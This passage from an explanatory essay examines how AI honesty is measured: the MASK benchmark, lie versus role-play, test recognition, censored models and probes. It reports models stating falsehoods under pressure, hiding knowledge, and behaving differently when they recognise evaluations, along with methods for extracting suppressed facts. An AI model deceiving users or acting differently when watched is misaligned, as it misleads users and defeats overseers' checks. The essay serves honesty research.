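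xAI's risk framework set a limit of 50% for a model's dishonesty rate on MASK. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that the company then released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9%. xAI argued that few people would use a coding model as a general assistant.

It is also unclear how well MASK scores predict deception in other settings. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared 12 models' MASK scores with how often they won as the impostor in a hidden-role game, and found no significant relationship. Twelve models are too few to rule out a relationship, and winning the game takes skill as well as willingness to deceive.

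### What a fuller protocol would add

MASK already follows several principles of expert elicitation. It asks neutral questions more than once, keeps them separate from the prompts that pressure the model, and does not assume that every model has a belief about every claim. It doesn't measure how uncertain the model is or how much harmless changes to the question change its answers.

| Feature | In MASK | In a fuller protocol |
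|---|---|---|
| Wording | One direct question, asked three times | Many neutral wordings, including the negated claim |
| Uncertainty | A yes, a no or a single number | A credence, or quantiles for a quantity |
| Consistency | Two related questions for yes-or-no claims | Related probabilities that should add up |
| Known answers | Used to score accuracy | Also used as seed questions to score calibration |
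| Irrelevant details | Screened out by the people who write the items | Added on purpose, to measure how far they move the answer |

The missing features matter most when a model is unsure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. A model with a credence of 0.55 that says "definitely yes" has misrepresented its belief, but its answers would count as consistent on a test that records only yes or no.

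Here is an invented example of how the fuller version would work. An evaluator wants to know whether a model will lie about a weedkiller. In ten fresh conversations, each with a different neutral wording, the model gives these probabilities that the product is toxic to bees:

0.82, 0.85, 0.87, 0.88, 0.90, 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.94, 0.95

The evaluator then makes the model a sales assistant for the manufacturer and has a customer ask the same question. To compare the new answer with the old ones, the evaluator converts the probabilities to log-odds, which spread out values near 0 and 1. The neutral answers have a mean of 2.20, equivalent to a probability of 0.90, and a standard deviation of 0.44. The distance of the pressured answer is

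z = (2.20 − log-odds of the pressured answer) / 0.44

If the sales assistant gives a probability of 0.40, its log-odds are −0.41 and z is 5.9, a much larger shift than any neutral rewording has produced. If it gives 0.80, z is only 1.8, and an eleventh neutral wording might have produced the same answer.

Repeating a single wording would have given a very different picture. If the evaluator had asked one question three times and got 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91, the standard deviation would have been about 0.006, and the harmless answer of 0.80 would have been nearly 18 standard deviations from the mean. Three close answers show that the model is consistent on one question, but not how much its answer depends on the wording. Anchors and framing can both move models' estimates, so an evaluator needs to measure this dependence before calling a gap suspicious.

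Even the drop to 0.40 doesn't prove that the model lied. The sales prompt might mention a "new formula", and the model might reasonably infer that the product has changed. Or it might treat the prompt as a request to write a salesman's lines, not to deceive a real customer. The evaluator can narrow this down with a matched control that keeps the sales scenario and its details but removes the reason to lie. For example, the prompt could add that the manufacturer wants customers to know the risks. If the model now gives 0.88, the setting and details didn't change its estimate. That leaves the incentive as the cause, but the model could still have been either lying or playing a role.

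### A lie, a performance or a change of mind

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers have very few examples they can confidently label as deception. They focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something, and they describe three ways to mistake other behaviour for it.

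A model's deception may be a reflex. A stick insect deceives birds without intending to, while a poker player bluffs to change what an opponent thinks. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers to any user called Alice, and it may have learned a habit without any view about what Alice will believe. To tell which kind of deception a model is engaged in, researchers have to vary the circumstances, for example by telling the model that Alice already knows the answer. A model that is trying to mislead her would then stop giving wrong answers, but one acting from simple habit would continue.

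Role-play is the problem that affects MASK most directly. In one item, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks after a breach whether they are still secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, which MASK would count as a lie. But it also described its posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was talking to the President or meant to fool anyone.

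The remaining possibility is that the prompt changes the model's belief. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini was then very hard to talk out of this claim without strong contrary evidence or prompts resembling a jailbreak. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect, which is some evidence that the original prompt changed what Gemini believed it was. By contrast, Gemini almost always dropped its MASK character when told that it could stop role-playing. A test that compared Gemini's claim to be Qwen with what it usually says about itself would count the claim as a lie, even though it may have been a sincere mistake.

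Ren and colleagues partly answer the role-play objection. After GPT-4o replied under pressure, they asked a follow-up question meant to remove the pressure, in effect whether its last statement was true. The model's admissions and denials matched MASK's labels in 83.6% of the cases that MASK had scored as clearly honest or clearly dishonest. This is good evidence that the model could recognize the falsehoods, and evidence against a lasting change of belief. It is weaker evidence of lying, because a model that was only playing a role might also admit afterward that its statements were untrue.

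xAI's answer is to stop counting replies in which the model is obviously and knowingly playing a part. That removes cases like the secret service agent, but it also creates a loophole. A model that writes a false press release "in character" has still produced a document that could mislead readers, and the grader has to decide how obvious the performance was and to whom.

An evaluator could instead drop intent from the definition of lying and look only for statements that the model believes to be false. Smith and colleagues think this is promising, since any strategic lie must include such a statement and examples are easier to collect. The approach suits an evaluator who mainly wants to know whether a model's report matches its belief. Even without intent, though, nobody has settled whether a line of fiction counts as a knowing falsehood, and the evaluator still has to establish what the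 model believes in the context where it made the statement.

A model's written reasoning can sometimes show whether its belief changed. When Mythos 5.1 notes in its reasoning that a conspiracy theory is false and then asserts it, its belief probably didn't change. But written reasoning isn't always faithful, and the same system card describes Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what its reasoning contains. Smith and colleagues expect that more capable models may deceive without putting the plan into words. If we labeled answers using only written reasoning, we would then mislabel those lies as honest.

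Smith and colleagues see more promise in models that act as well as talk. They compare the problem to predicting an animal's behaviour. Anyone who knows what a dog wants and sees what it does can usually guess what it believes. With a chatbot, the evaluator is unsure what it wants and what it believes, and can observe only what it says. An agent that runs code or sends emails provides more evidence, because its actions can contradict its words. In the weedkiller example, the evaluator could keep the sales prompt in place and have the model program a sprayer to avoid harming bees. If the program never sprays during flowering, the model still treats the product as toxic. Even then, the theorem about near-rational decision-makers implies that a model that consistently acted on its false number would go undetected.

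### Models that recognise a test

A model's honesty score on a test describes its ordinary use only if it behaves the same way in both. Smith and colleagues asked four Google models whether they would be likely to see various system prompts in real deployment. All but Gemma, a small open model, rated most types of MASK prompt much less plausible than a set of prompts from real applications. Larger, newer models generally rated the MASK prompts least plausible.

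The question may itself have raised suspicion, so they also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for the most probable job of each prompt's author. It very often guessed an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer for the MASK prompts, but rarely for the real ones. Still, both questions led the model to think about where the prompt came from, which it may not do when it simply replies.

Models often recognize tests without mentioning it. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model of that name can often distinguish evaluations from real use even when it doesn't say so. In xAI's safety audits, Grok 4.20 mentioned being tested at a rate of 0.09, and the company acknowledges that silent recognition could be more common.

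Recognising the test could raise or lower a model's MASK score, and it is hard to say which. The model may answer more honestly because it is being tested, or it may state falsehoods more readily because a fictional scenario has nobody to deceive. Anthropic tested the first possibility by suppressing internal features linked to test recognition in Claude Opus 4.7. The model then behaved somewhat more deceptively, an effect the company described as modest. Comparing pressured replies with neutral ones doesn't remove the problem, because the story around the pressure prompt looks much more like a test than a neutral question about mammoths does.

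A more convincing scenario makes role-play less likely, but it also makes the model more likely to really change its belief. Ren and colleagues already avoided stock names such as "ABC Company" in MASK. The prompts that Smith and colleagues used to tell Gemini it was Qwen seemed far more plausible to all four models than MASK's did, but they also seemed to change Gemini's belief.

### When neutral questions also get false answers

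Comparing a model's statements with its answer to a neutral question fails if post-training has taught the model to answer even the neutral question falsely. Under MASK's rules, a model that gives the false answer every time is honestly reporting a false belief, and one that sometimes gives the true answer has no belief. MASK therefore cannot classify either model as lying.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies real models of this kind. Models from Chinese developers often refuse to answer questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs, or answer falsely. But they occasionally answer correctly, so they do contain the knowledge.

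The researchers had GPT-5.2 generate 960 questions on 12 such subjects, selected the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, and used 90 of those as the test. They also used GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model, to compile over 1,500 facts that good answers might include, and had another model check them. They asked Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B each question ten times, and counted a fact as recovered if the ten answers stated it more often than they contradicted it. They then tried to get the models to state more of the facts.

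| Method | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a transcript | Dropped the chat format and had the model continue a text in which an "Unbiased AI" corrects a censored one | One of the strongest methods |
| Starting the answer | Wrote the first words of the reply, restating the question as a fact | Notably more true facts |
| Examples | Put 16 truthful answers on unrelated subjects before the question | Consistently very effective |
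| Honesty training | Trained the model on honest replies about unrelated subjects | Recovered 73% of the facts from Qwen3-VL-8B, up from 26% |
| Writing as the user | Had the model continue the user's side of the conversation | Less honest than plain questions |

None of the methods taught the models anything about the censored subjects, so the recovered facts must have come from what the models had already learned. The first and third methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B, which had scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty on plain questions. No method removed all the false claims.

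These results cast doubt on whether careful neutral questioning can reveal a model's beliefs. The transcript method breaks the rules of a good interview by telling the model that one kind of answer is biased and inviting it to play a character who gives the other kind. It worked here because the researchers already knew which answers were true. If the model's ordinary answer were correct, the same prompt might elicit a false one, and an evaluator who didn't know the correct answer couldn't tell the difference.

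Examples from random, unrelated chats also made the models noticeably more truthful, as did training on a standard set of chat data, though neither method appeals to honesty. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that these methods weaken the model's ability to hide information, perhaps because the censorship training doesn't carry over well to long conversations. An evaluator could therefore check whether a model's answer to a neutral question changes after a page of irrelevant conversation. If it does, something other than the model's knowledge was shaping one of the two answers.

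The models were also surprisingly good at judging their own replies. When the researchers showed a censored model its own reply as if another model had written it, and asked whether the reply was accurate, the model did nearly as well as the uncensored GPT-4.1 mini. This task was easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers had excluded replies that mixed truth and falsehood. Asking for a confession in the same conversation was less reliable. Qwen3-32B made more false confessions, and Qwen3-VL-8B confessed more often after truthful replies than after untruthful ones. These results are a reason for caution about the follow-up question that Ren and colleagues put to GPT-4o.

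The censored models make claims that contradict information they have learned, but they may not be lying, because the cause may be a trained reflex with no intention behind it. These claims still count as reporting failures in an honesty test, and comparing pressured answers with neutral ones misses them completely.

### Planted secrets and planted beliefs

Researchers can also create the hidden knowledge themselves. Smith and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Cywiński and others trained models to assume that the user was a man or a woman and never to say so directly. The assumption still affected the models' other answers, so the researchers could confirm it without the models stating it. Casademunt and colleagues report that starting the model's reply for it and writing as the user had both been very successful at extracting secrets from models like these. Yet writing as the user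 made the censored models less honest. A technique's success on planted secrets is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work on hidden knowledge that arises in ordinary training.

Implanting false facts seems to offer an even cleaner test, because the evaluator would know both the model's belief and its statement in advance. Suppose researchers teach a model that cakes bake at 450°F, then train it to tell users 350°F. Its statement would be true but still a lie by MASK's definition. The evaluator could then see which questions revealed the difference between what the model believed and what it said.

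It is hard to confirm that a model knows a planted fact. Slocum and colleagues found that implanted facts usually took hold, but the most blatantly false ones did not, and they could only tell by questioning the model, challenging it and giving it tasks that depended on the fact. Smith and colleagues object that this is circular, because researchers plant a belief to avoid having to measure one and then have to measure it to confirm that it is there. If researchers have also trained the model to hide the belief, direct questions can't confirm it. The best remaining choice is a belief with consequences beyond what the model says about it, such as the oven setting in Slocum and colleagues' coding task. This is a practical limit on which beliefs researchers can study, but it doesn't make the approach unworkable.

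### Looking inside the model

A probe could in principle avoid these problems by reading the model's internal state while it makes the suspect statement. Levinstein and Herrmann showed that early probes did poorly on sentences containing "not". Newer ones, such as Mendozza and Søgaard's, work better across subjects. Casademunt and colleagues had some success on the censored models with probes that were not trained on anything about Chinese politics.

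To train those last probes, the researchers showed a model pairs of conversations in which it gave the same answer, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal. The user had asked for accurate information in one and false information in the other. The probe learned to use the model's internal activity to tell the two conversations apart. On the censored replies, it did almost as well as Qwen3-VL-8B's own verdicts and less well than Qwen3-32B's, and it used a fraction of the compute. The researchers tried ten versions of the instructions and every layer of each model, and kept the combination that did best on their evaluation sets, which included ten censored questions, so an evaluator with no labelled examples couldn't have made the same choice.

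A probe like this might respond to the intention to deceive, the falsehood of a statement, or an instruction to be inaccurate. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) suggests that the first two are hard to separate. The researchers used different kinds of examples to choose a small share of the weights in five models, edited those weights, and measured how often the models then lied when told to.

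| Examples used to choose the weights | Average change in lying, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| An order to state a falsehood | −13.5 |
| A falsehood in a piece of fiction | −22.2 |
| A falsehood presented as a mistake | −18.3 |
| A true statement in other words | +0.1 |
| None (random edits of the same size) | +0.3 |

Edits derived from fiction and from mistakes reduced lying more than edits derived from lies did. In Llama-3.1-8B, the fiction edits cut the lying rate from 60.9% to 9.0%. These models, which have at most 8 billion parameters, seem to use much of the same machinery to write false sentences, whether they are lies, mistakes or fiction. If that holds for larger models, a probe that detects this machinery will respond to both fiction and lies, so it can't settle the dispute about role-play.

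Changing a model's internal activity can also make it more honest without showing what it believed. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) raised Llama-3.3-70B's honesty on MASK from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%, depending on the method. The gains were largest where the model had the relevant facts available and smaller on questions about statistics. This is useful to developers, but it has the same drawback for evaluators as retraining because the answers come from an altered model.

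Smith and colleagues raise the more basic question of whether lies have anything in common for a probe to find. A chess program may regularly attack by moving one piece out of another's way, and an opponent can learn to expect this. But the program may have no internal feature for the tactic, because each instance results from a separate search through possible moves. Deception could likewise be a pattern that people see in a model's behaviour but that has no single internal cause. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) similarly favours detectors aimed at particular kinds of deception.

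A probe for truth has to establish less than a probe for deception, because it only has to show whether the model still represents a claim as true while denying it. In the weedkiller example, the evaluator would fit the probe on neutral questions and then read it during the sales conversation. If the probe still classified "toxic to bees" as true while the model told the customer otherwise, it would be much less likely that the model's belief had changed. A reading of "false" would be harder to interpret. Lampinen and colleagues saw the direction for truth reverse as a model switched roles in a conversation, so the reading might reflect the model's role rather than a change of belief.

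False alarms limit what any detector can do on its own. Casademunt and colleagues also calculated the threshold at which their probe would wrongly flag 1% of ordinary replies. Suppose a model lies in one reply out of 1,000 and a probe set at that threshold catches 60% of the lies. Among 100,000 replies, it would correctly flag 60 lies and wrongly flag 999 honest replies, so only about 6% of the flagged replies would be lies. The evaluator would have to investigate each flagged reply by other means, starting with what the model says about the same claim when it has no reason to lie.
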